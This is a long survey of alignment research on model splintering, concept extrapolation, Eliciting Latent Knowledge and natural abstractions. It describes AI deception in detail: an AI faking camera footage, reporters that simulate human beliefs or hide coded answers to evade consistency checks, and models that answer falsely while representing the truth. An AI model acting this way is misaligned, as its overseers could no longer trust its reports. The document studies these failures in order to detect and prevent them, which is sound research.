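Armstrong's most helpful examples are historical. He imagines that Homer programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. People in honor cultures would have seen honor as one definite thing, but the word has since covered reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and much else. A Victorian machine instructed to protect women would have relied on a concept that was already splintering. In middle-class England before 1870, people could predict someone's property rights, duties and expected behavior from the fact that the person wore dresses in public, but they could predict much less from it now.

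Happiness may be the next concept to divide. Happy people today tend to have friends, good health, a certain mix of hormones and a continuous sense of who they are. Armstrong says the question of whether a being without continuous experience could be happy has no answer yet, and that people will have to choose one. He thinks some choices are better than others, since statues of happy people should not count as happy.

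He asks what advice would have helped Homer, and rules out telling him to use modern concepts, because those will splinter too. This example separates two situations that look alike to an AI. In the first, people know what they mean but haven't fully explained it, so more examples will help. In the second, they have never decided what they mean, so asking them again will only produce the same uncertainty. De Blanc's map and Demski's classifier treat the two situations the same way.

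### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman thought Armstrong had merged two different problems, a system meeting unfamiliar data and a learning system changing its own model. Holtman argued that only the second is splintering. Suppose a program that sorts color photographs into cats and dogs is trained only on black cats and white dogs, and learns to go by color. It will mistake a white cat for a dog, but its model has not changed, since it has the same features and probabilities as before. In many designs, from AIXI to most neural networks, the set of features never changes.

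Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a method for handling one problem might handle the other. Holtman answered that the two problems need different kinds of prevention. An engineer can avoid unfamiliar data by controlling the AI's surroundings or teaching it to detect when they have changed, but avoiding dangerous refinements requires changing how the AI learns. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies, such as switching the AI off, may be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what the AI could do for itself without being switched off.

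Under Armstrong's definitions, a move to a larger set of environments with the same features already counts as a refinement, so the cat photographs fit his framework. But as Holtman's example shows, this may not help, because the photograph program keeps no record of E and so never reaches a point at which it could check its goal. A designer would have to add that record first.

Holtman advised defining rewards only in terms of symbols that survive every refinement, namely sensor readings and motor commands. That prevents splintering, but it has the same drawback de Blanc found in goals about sensations. Holtman also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case. Armstrong said detection would always be a matter of degree.

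### What "natural" means

Armstrong's definition of splintering depends on vague terms, which he himself called "weaselly." He did not say how simple a refactoring must be to count as natural, or how much two refactorings must differ to count as substantially different.

Simplicity also depends on the features a model starts with. Armstrong points out that it can matter a great deal whether a new model records the temperature itself or only how far it is from a standard value. A rule that is short in one vocabulary can be long in the other. He compares the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up color word that applies to green things before some date and to blue things after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and "green" seems simpler only to someone who already speaks in terms of green and blue. An AI that invents its own features might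 have simple definitions for concepts that people find bizarre and complicated ones for concepts that people find natural.

A commenter gave a case in which the natural extension is wrong. A factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A robot that sorts rubes from bleggs should leave these two alone, but "every rube except the one in the case" is the sort of rule the definition excludes. The commenter thought asking people could fix this, but only if the AI's model contained enough features for the AI to notice that the display case was special.

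Armstrong later reworked the framework in *Generalised models as a category*, using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. A relation r takes the place of q and can connect any number of old environments with any number of new ones. Armstrong's slides give the rule that r has to obey. For any set E₀ of old environments,

Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)),

and the same must hold in the other direction. If the old model gives a 30 percent chance of finding a rube, for example, then all the new environments that r connects with rubes must together have a chance of at least 30 percent. The slides also list the weaknesses of this version. It handles changes of environment well, but it does not properly include features or improvements to Q, and this makes changes of model hard to understand. That is a serious gap, because understanding such changes was the purpose of the project.

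### From splintering to concept extrapolation

The solution Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman sought was a way to carry a concept safely from one model to another. They called this concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a value. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of their main posts, mentions the extreme case of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in a similarly titled primer that AI alignment requires this ability.

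*Reward splintering for AI design* describes how people might extend a value that has splintered. They can ask which extension is simplest, which is most consistent with their other values, or which shows most respect for individuals. If several extensions remain, they may have to accept a conservative mixture and admit that there is nothing further to learn. The AI would do this with human guidance at first and continue alone once people could no longer follow.

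Which channel the machine opens can depend on how it mixes the two readings. In the bay, averaging them makes the two channels equal, while taking the lower value for each animal gives a whale a value of 0, so the machine opens the northern channel. Both rules are reasonable ways to be cautious, so calling the mixture conservative does not determine which channel the machine should open.

By the time of his September 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute to work on the problem at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford. The company's first demonstrations used pictures. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, recreated an old and probably untrue story about a program meant to spot tanks in forests. All its pictures of tanks came from sunny days and all its pictures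 of empty forests from overcast ones, so it learned to recognize the weather. The company reported that its technology could automatically separate the two interpretations, tanks and weather. When a reader asked how it worked, Leask and colleagues promised the details in a later paper.

The company also published a test for other researchers, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with a word written on it. In the labeled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD", so a program could learn to classify either the expressions or the words. A second, unlabeled set includes all four combinations of expression and word. A successful program uses this set to detect both possible classifiers, builds them, and prompts a person to label a picture that the two classify differently.

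### The CoinRun experiment

Aligned AI's most detailed published result concerns CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues had trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they put coins elsewhere, the agents still ran skillfully to the right and often missed them. The training rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right".

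Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite model splintering as background and treat this failure as a test of concept extrapolation. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent, called ACE (for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), started with the same kind of training and then went through further stages:

1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards there.
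2. The algorithm compared these images with situations that had or had not earned a reward in training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
3. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

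A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidates without asking the person. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels, along with a baseline that moved right regardless of its observations.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

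The baseline's score is high because many coins lie on the way to the right end. The standard agent scored 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, and ACE scored 16.20 above it. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of levels. The agents' behavior also supports the researchers' interpretation. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while ACE turns back to get the coin.

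Still, ACE missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers cannot examine how it found its two candidates. More varied training is a simpler remedy where it is possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed within the rightmost 20 percent of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. But a designer can vary the coin's position only after realizing that it might matter. ACE found the ambiguity in unlabeled images, so it is more relevant to goals that nobody knows are ambiguous.

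The experiment addresses Holtman's problem of unfamiliar data better than it addresses an ontological crisis, because the game looks the same before and after the coins move, and the agent never has to replace its basic description of the world. The question put to the human was also easy, since the person already knew that the coin was the goal of the game. A person shown images of a cod and a whale might not already know the answer.

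### Extending the values of current models

Armstrong returned to the subject in a series of posts under the name "value generalisation". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) argues that an AI needs a built-in method for extending its values, and that learning to extend ordinary concepts will not provide one. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and drop the idea of a vital force that animates living things, but an AI with the goal of preventing suffering cannot drop "suffering" when its new model no longer contains that concept. Something has to replace it in the goal, and no observation can show that the replacement is right.

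He concedes that a method for extending values would probably help an AI extend its other concepts too, and so make it more powerful. He would rather develop the method early, in weaker systems, than add it to strong ones later.

One of Armstrong's informal tests concerns how a model chooses concepts. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to one of Anthropic's Claude models, but called the chicken a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. The model recognized the allusion to Plato but assumed the fellow was human and defended him. Armstrong admits the wording was misleading. A single trick question is weak evidence, but it shows how a description can settle a moral question before any reasoning about values begins.

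Ordinary training might extend values well enough without a special method. A commenter on Armstrong's series pointed out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and expected their values to carry over to about as wide a range of situations as people's values do. In situations no society has faced, the models would become uncertain, as people would. The commenter also expected them to inherit human faults, such as behaving less well when nobody is watching.

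Armstrong accepts that larger models or more human corrections might produce the ability to extend values. He doubts either method is reliable, because a model might learn to deceive people before it learns to extend their values correctly. It could also work out what people would want and still pursue something else. With an explicit method, designers could build the extended values into the AI's goals from the start.

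Even if the commenter is right, a model that takes its values from people will have the same gaps in its values as they do. Those values would not settle whether a being without continuous experience can be happy, and someone would still have to choose an answer.

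## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting an AI to report what its model represents

Armstrong wanted AIs to extend concepts to cases that people had never settled. Paul Christiano worked on cases in which people know exactly what they mean. If a thief swaps a diamond for a fake, for example, the diamond is clearly gone. An AI that predicted the theft may represent this fact in its model and still not report it. Getting the AI to report such facts became known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

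Eliciting latent knowledge turned a problem about goals into one about answering questions. If people could ask an AI whether its plan would really leave the diamond in place, and could trust the answer, they could judge plans in their own terms, without having to write a goal in the AI's ontology.

### Facts that nobody can check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can check each prediction against what she actually says. The model may also infer what Alice is thinking, because that helps it predict her words, but the trainers have nothing to check those inferences against. Christiano calls such information inaccessible, since the trainers can reach it only indirectly, for instance by asking the model what Alice would say in different situations.

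Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a society that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. The society trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network learns to predict them accurately. This accuracy suggests that the network has captured something about how planets move, but it does not give the society a theory of gravity.

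In a 2021 post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano put the problem in mathematical form. A person has a world model with states s and probabilities P. The AI has a different model, with states s′ and probabilities P′. Both models predict the same kind of observation ω, such as a video. A translation map φ (Christiano calls it c) takes each state of the AI's model to a state of the person's. There are then two ways to answer a question q:

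intended answer = Answer(q, φ(P′(s′ | ω)))

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

The first works out what is happening in the AI's model and translates the result, while the second predicts what a person would conclude from the same video.

Suppose the question is whether there is a cat in the room, and the video shows one. In one state of the AI's model the cat is there, and in another someone has hacked the camera. The map φ distinguishes these states because people understand hacked cameras, but the second method treats them the same because the video is identical in both.

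Christiano worried that training would produce the second method because it might be simpler. The first needs φ, which could be very complicated if the AI classifies plants and animals in an unfamiliar way, while the second needs only a description of the person's model. He admitted that this argument felt shaky and offered it mainly as a hard case for testing proposals.

Christiano also asked whether the intended answer would be good enough. If the AI's plan involves machines too small for the human model to represent, φ discards them, and people who ask whether they are in control may be told "yes" while the machines are steering events. He tentatively concluded that this would be acceptable, because events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. For example, the machines might bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that people eventually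 choose to make more paperclips. People could learn of the bias without learning how the machines caused it. This seems right as long as the AI has reasoned about those consequences and someone asks about them.

### A diamond behind a camera

In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem at length in ARC's report. Their main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI to do it. Unlike MIRI's diamond maximizer, this AI only has to guard the one diamond.

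The AI's main component is a predictor. Given the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop the thief, and another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

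More cameras would help, but ARC did not want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. ARC also thought it dangerous to be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. It preferred to question the predictor, which presumably represents the tampering somewhere, since it can predict what the camera will show afterward.

To find out what a predictor's model represents, researchers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

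ARC tests this plan on an imaginary predictor whose world model is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others. The people's world model is also a Bayes net, but with different variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A direct translator would find which of the predictor's points contain the diamond and report the matching value of the people's variable. A human simulator would work out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

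The two reporters might answer "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two rows but not the third, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores in training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the AI then has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. Any mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, as in Demski's bridge-building example.

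ARC developed its ideas through a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world, even an unlikely one, in which the method fails. ARC feared that a method that worked on today's systems might fail on later ones before anyone could replace it, so it wanted a method with no known counterexample.

ARC also restricted the questions, counting a failure only if the answer is clearly wrong and the AI clearly knew better. Swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not. The whales in the bay would not count either, since the villagers have not settled whether a whale is a fish. ARC has no formal definition of what it means for an AI to know something. It looks for a feature of the AI's calculations that improves the AI's predictions by tracking the fact.

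### Better training data

An obvious remedy is to train the reporter on cases that would fool a human observer, using labels from someone who knows the truth. In ARC's first version, one person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could discover. The operator exploits one, but the observers think of only three others, so they miss the tampering, and a reporter that imitates them gets the answer wrong.

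The breaker replies that a reporter could simulate a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter would match the operator's labels perfectly, but it would still fail if the AI corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people about transistors and everything else relevant. But the predictor learned its model through gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a network to reduce its errors, which may produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science. ARC compares a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more resources to train. ARC wanted a method that required only slightly more resources than building the unsafe system, because developers might otherwise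 skip it.

A third proposal, imitative generalization, is to look for the change to people's world model that would let them predict best. People would adopt the improved model and use it to label the data. But the best model may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could use it to predict videos but not to say whether the diamond was safe. The builder would still need a translation map, even after improving the data in every way available.

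### What ARC took from earlier work

ARC uses "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main task is to find the correspondence. In general, the AI's internal workings might be much messier, and might include their own learning or planning processes. ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

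*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the classic example, an AI that models the world in terms of more fundamental physics instead of familiar objects, as useful but unlikely. It raises a greater concern about models whose workings match no human abstraction, since researchers could already recognize only some of the structures inside large language models.

ARC gives MIRI researchers much of the credit for earlier work on the problem. It describes de Blanc's paper as the first account of the problem that it knows of, and considers the pointers problem essentially equivalent. It also considered the title "narrow ontology identification" for its own report. ARC sees model splintering as the other half of the subject, the problem of extending a translation that already works in clear cases.

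ARC also gives a counterexample to de Blanc's method. In state X, a thief has altered the sensors so that everything looks like state Y. De Blanc's procedure scores a map by how well it reproduces the old model's predictions, so the best-scoring map matches X with Y. The procedure therefore finds the human simulator. This flaw could not appear in de Blanc's corridor example because the agent's sensors were always accurate.

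### Penalizing the human simulator

If the data cannot distinguish the two reporters, training might still favor the honest one by penalizing some feature of how the other works. ARC considers several such penalties.

| Penalty on reporters that | Why it might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are complicated | A human simulator must contain a whole human world model | Translating a big enough predictor could be more complicated than that |
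| Compute for a long time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reasoning within the human model may be quick compared with searching a huge predictor |
| Use results that the predictor calculates late | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | The predictor may know what people will believe before it knows what is true |
| Work with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, but a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
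| Give answers that do not fit together across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A simulator may learn to look consistent |

In the counterexample to the third penalty, a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it has not yet computed whether the theft happens. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

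The consistency penalty seems more promising. In ARC's example, a pattern of memory access, X, can corrupt the camera. When X occurs, the predictor gives a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what X does and would give each of these events a 1 percent chance.

A human simulator explains the predictor's 50 percent chance of a reassuring video as a person would, dividing it equally between tampering and a successful defense. It reports each in about 25 percent of cases and almost never reports both. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 percent of cases. The direct translator doesn't show this pattern, so trainers could penalize reporters that do.

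The breaker responds with a simulator that looks for these patterns and adjusts its answers to hide them. The simulator has to know where the human model goes wrong, which might require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal most of the same errors with little computation. ARC considered this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

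For protecting a real system at short notice, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting any plan if even one of them reports tampering. This is sensible because only one reporter has to notice each problem. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

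### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new training methods. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to survive every counterexample published so far, but not to solve the problem. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the center, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu, ran the contest mostly to find researchers to hire.

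The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the top prize of $50,000. Most entries explored ideas the center had already considered. The center published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 percent of the entries.

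The most popular idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, since honest answers ought to be informative. But a reporter could also earn the reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions people cannot settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI would learn the code, but the answers would be useless to people.

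Another family of proposals built on the idea, already present in Christiano's 2021 post, that honest answers should change smoothly as the situation changes. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. At that point a human simulator, which reported all the earlier thefts, abruptly stops reporting them, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer throughout. A trainer could penalize sudden changes, but would need a way to tell when two situations are close. The size of the change in the predictor's internal state may be a poor measure, because if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes that state but greatly changes what it represents.

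Abram Demski proposed a causal test. The trainers alter the predictor's state until the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, run the predictor from there, and check whether the reporter's other answers make sense. The center replied that a dishonest reporter could check one part of the predictor for signs of such alterations, treat any it found as a coded description of the imaginary case, and answer as a person would.

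The proposal closest to de Blanc's original problem was to train a series of reporters, one for each stage of the predictor's growth. The first predictor would be simple enough for honest translation to be easy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This fails if the predictor's ontology, its way of modeling the world, changes suddenly. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor might track individual cells and later begin to track gliders, patterns that move across the grid. The reporter would then have to learn a whole new translation at once, and learning to simulate a person might be easier.

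The contest shows that honest reporting is hard to guarantee, but not that trained models will learn human simulators. Nearly all the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the AI's model, and the Alignment Research Center itself said that such situations might or might not arise in practice.

### Would a solution prove too much?

In the 2022 forum argument about automated ontology identification, mentioned earlier, the writers imagined a method that learns to answer a yes-or-no question from an "easy set" of cases that people can label perfectly. The method must meet two conditions:

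1. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
2. It correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

Both conditions seem modest, but any new "yes" is sure to be right, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If the AI's developers can always find a predictor whose calculations bear on the remaining cases, this process can stop only when it has covered every case. The writers did not prove that it would reach that point.

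Some of those cases would require a judgment about values. For example, a robotic surgeon might turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A system that correctly answered "Is the dog healthy?" and "Is the diamond in the vault?" in these cases would seem to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, even though it was trained only on factual answers. The system could refuse to extend a concept too far, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that knowing when to stop would also require knowledge of human values. It conjectures that no method could handle these cases using only factual training data, and acknowledges that it has no formal proof.

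One reader replied that the system could answer "ambiguous", since a planner that looks only for plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe does not need a verdict on every strange case. A second reader pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers in every case considered, but its troubling conclusion concerns cases where the question's meaning is unclear. Those cases should have been excluded from the start. If they were included, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists would already be doubtful.

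A third reader expected the process to stop by itself at a set of cases that clearly follow from the examples. The writers replied with the example of the dog, asking how a system would know that mirroring a body is dangerous when moving or rotating it is harmless.

The second reply seems to defeat the argument as a proof that ELK is impossible, because ARC had asked only for clear answers to clear questions. The dog example still shows a limit of the narrow approach. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think "Is the dog healthy?" was a clear question, and only someone who understood the surgery would think to ask whether the dog could eat.

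### Jenner's question

Later in 2022, Erik Jenner asked other alignment researchers how they were dealing with ontology identification. One respondent doubted that the concept was useful and suggested that it might be like the theorems showing that no learning method works well on every possible problem. Every successful AI has to get around those theorems, but engineers gain little by thinking about them.

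Jenner accepted that the right translation might emerge from ordinary training. Researchers have seen many examples of networks generalizing well, but Jenner did not think they had comparable evidence about translation between ontologies. The concept had also changed Jenner's plans. Jenner had once seen building an excellent psychological model of human irrationality as a possible, though difficult, way to work out what people value. Jenner now thought that even a perfect model would express those values in human terms, and somebody would still have to translate them for the AI.

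Jenner added that the concept connects problems that otherwise look unrelated, such as checking whether an AI is thinking about seizing power and deciding whether a researcher has interpreted a neuron correctly. The respondent agreed that a strong form of ELK was probably more tractable than the psychological approach.

### Looking for truth inside language models

Experimenters meanwhile tried to read a language model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues did this without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" (x⁺) and one answering "no" (x⁻), and trained a probe, a simple function p that converts the activations for a statement into a probability that it is true. The probe had to minimize

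[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly, which suggested that a model can represent a truth it does not state.

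The method depends on truth being the feature that best fits these conditions. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other features fit equally well. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. When the researchers added one of two random words to each prompt, the probes often learned to detect the word. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to report her opinion instead of the right answer. ARC feared that a reporter would do much the same, finding what somebody believes and presenting it as fact.

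Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues built a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors on 12 sets of questions when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on prompts without "Bob", applied them to prompts with the name, and measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. On this measure, the best method recovered 89 percent of the accuracy lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75 percent when the new questions were also harder than those used to train the probe.

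This is good evidence that a model can keep an accurate representation while giving false answers. It is weaker evidence about ontology mismatch, because the researchers had taught a small quirk to models that already represented the answers in a simple form. ARC had expected such cases to be easy, and expected difficulty with models in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the activations.

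Work from 2025 has used more realistic tests than these experiments and has made further progress on learning without labels. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter model in situations such as concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered it too unreliable as a defense.

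In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model search for consistent labels that it could predict from one another, then trained the model on them. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked as well as training on correct labels. It failed to find an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which was not prominent in the model. The method therefore finds concepts already prominent in the model, as Farquhar and colleagues would have predicted. Truth may usually be one of them, but the method would miss a concept that matters to people and is obscure to the AI.

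### ARC's programme since the contest

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a mathematical account of why a network behaves as it does. It described its paper on the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them, as central to its approach to ELK. ARC also hoped to use a related method, mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why the diamond normally appears on camera, they could notice when it appeared for a different reason, without translating the AI's whole model.

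*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By December 2025, according to the account, the center had reorganized its work around the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any type of network, a calculation based on its internal structure can estimate its average behavior at least as well as running it on random inputs.

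*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's 2026 agenda, explains how estimating a network's behavior from its inner workings could help with safety. A network might behave well on every input that testers try but catastrophically on a rare one, and such an estimate could reveal this before anyone saw it happen. The center has a method that works on average across simple networks with random weights, but it does not have one for a large trained model.

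Anomaly detection is the part of the agenda most like ELK, but Winer says it has mostly been set aside for now. Nobody at the center has turned it into a precise conjecture, and he cannot explain how it would work. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to, which includes the problem of distinguishing an AI that improves the world from one that only makes its user think it does.

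Christiano returned to the center as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He still believes that explanations could help define training goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, such as the diamond rather than its picture. The center has spent little time on that step recently because he expects finding any explanations at all to be harder.

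## Whether different minds form the same concepts

Most of ARC's counterexamples involve an AI whose concepts are very different from human ones. If capable minds tend to form the same concepts, people might find a variable for "diamond" already in an AI's model, and the translation between its concepts and theirs would be short. John Wentworth hoped for something like this when he posed the pointers problem, the difficulty of aiming an AI at things that exist only in people's models.

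### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposed that the physical world allows good summaries of this kind, that they are the objects and concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. He reasoned that most of a system's details have little detectable effect far away. A person across the room can see how fast a gear turns, but noise wipes out the effects of any one atom's jitter before they reach that person. A mind that wants to predict how the gear will affect its surroundings therefore needs to know the gear's speed and can ignore the motion of individual atoms.

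Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and separated two ideas in it. The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis describes what abstractions are, and says they depend only on information that many parts of a system carry, such as a gear's speed, which can be determined from any patch of the gear. The reviewers then divided the universality hypothesis into smaller claims that need separate evidence.

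| Claim | Example | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world allows small, useful summaries | A logic diagram replaces a chip's electrons | Hardly anyone disputes this |
| Minds draw on one limited stock of summaries | No mind tracks the motion of a particular atom in a gear | Different minds keep different information |
| The stock is roughly discrete | It includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them | Concepts shade into one another |
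| Any general mind can learn the whole stock | An adult who sees snow for the first time soon has the concept | Some of an AI's concepts may be too complex for people |
| People and machine learning models both use it | A chess program acquires human chess concepts | Each side relies on concepts of its own |

One commenter on the 2021 post argued that concepts depend on the task a person is doing. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. Wentworth replied that goals affect which concepts a mind picks up, much as a lack of data does, but not which concepts are available. In his view, an alien with no interest in Earth may never form the concept of a tree, but there is no natural concept that is almost but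 not quite "tree". If he is right, researchers could define a human concept precisely without a detailed theory of human values.

A discrete set of natural concepts would leave only a few of the endless possible ways to classify the whales in the bay. It would still leave more than one, because grouping animals by shape and by descent both look natural.

Critics have also found the universality hypothesis hard to test, because it makes a claim about "most" minds and nobody has specified which minds that covers. One participant in these debates asked what would count as strong evidence against it if pairs of systems with different concepts do not. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis outright.

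### Gaps in the early mathematics

Wentworth's early results concerned information at a distance, the idea he had used to track a flower through a simulated garden. His telephone theorem considers a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like people passing a whispered message. The amount of information about the start of the chain can never grow along the way, so it settles at some level, and the information that remains in the limit passes on without further loss. He identified abstractions with this remaining information.

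The reviewers objected that useful concepts belong to the middle of the chain. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so it would be lost in the theorem's infinite limit.

They also pointed out that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position is then enough to determine which side both are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't determine the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

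Another objection is that information theory doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract information. A good cipher preserves every bit of a message, but nobody without the key can read it. Two minds could similarly hold the same information in forms that neither could translate in practice.

Wentworth accepted the points about limits and encoding and said he was working on both. He disagreed with the point about variables, arguing that physical effects are local, which strongly favors dividing the world into neighboring patches. One reviewer was unconvinced because the center of mass is also a reasonable variable. They agreed that there had been few experiments, a weakness for a hypothesis that Wentworth himself considered mainly empirical.

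### Natural latents

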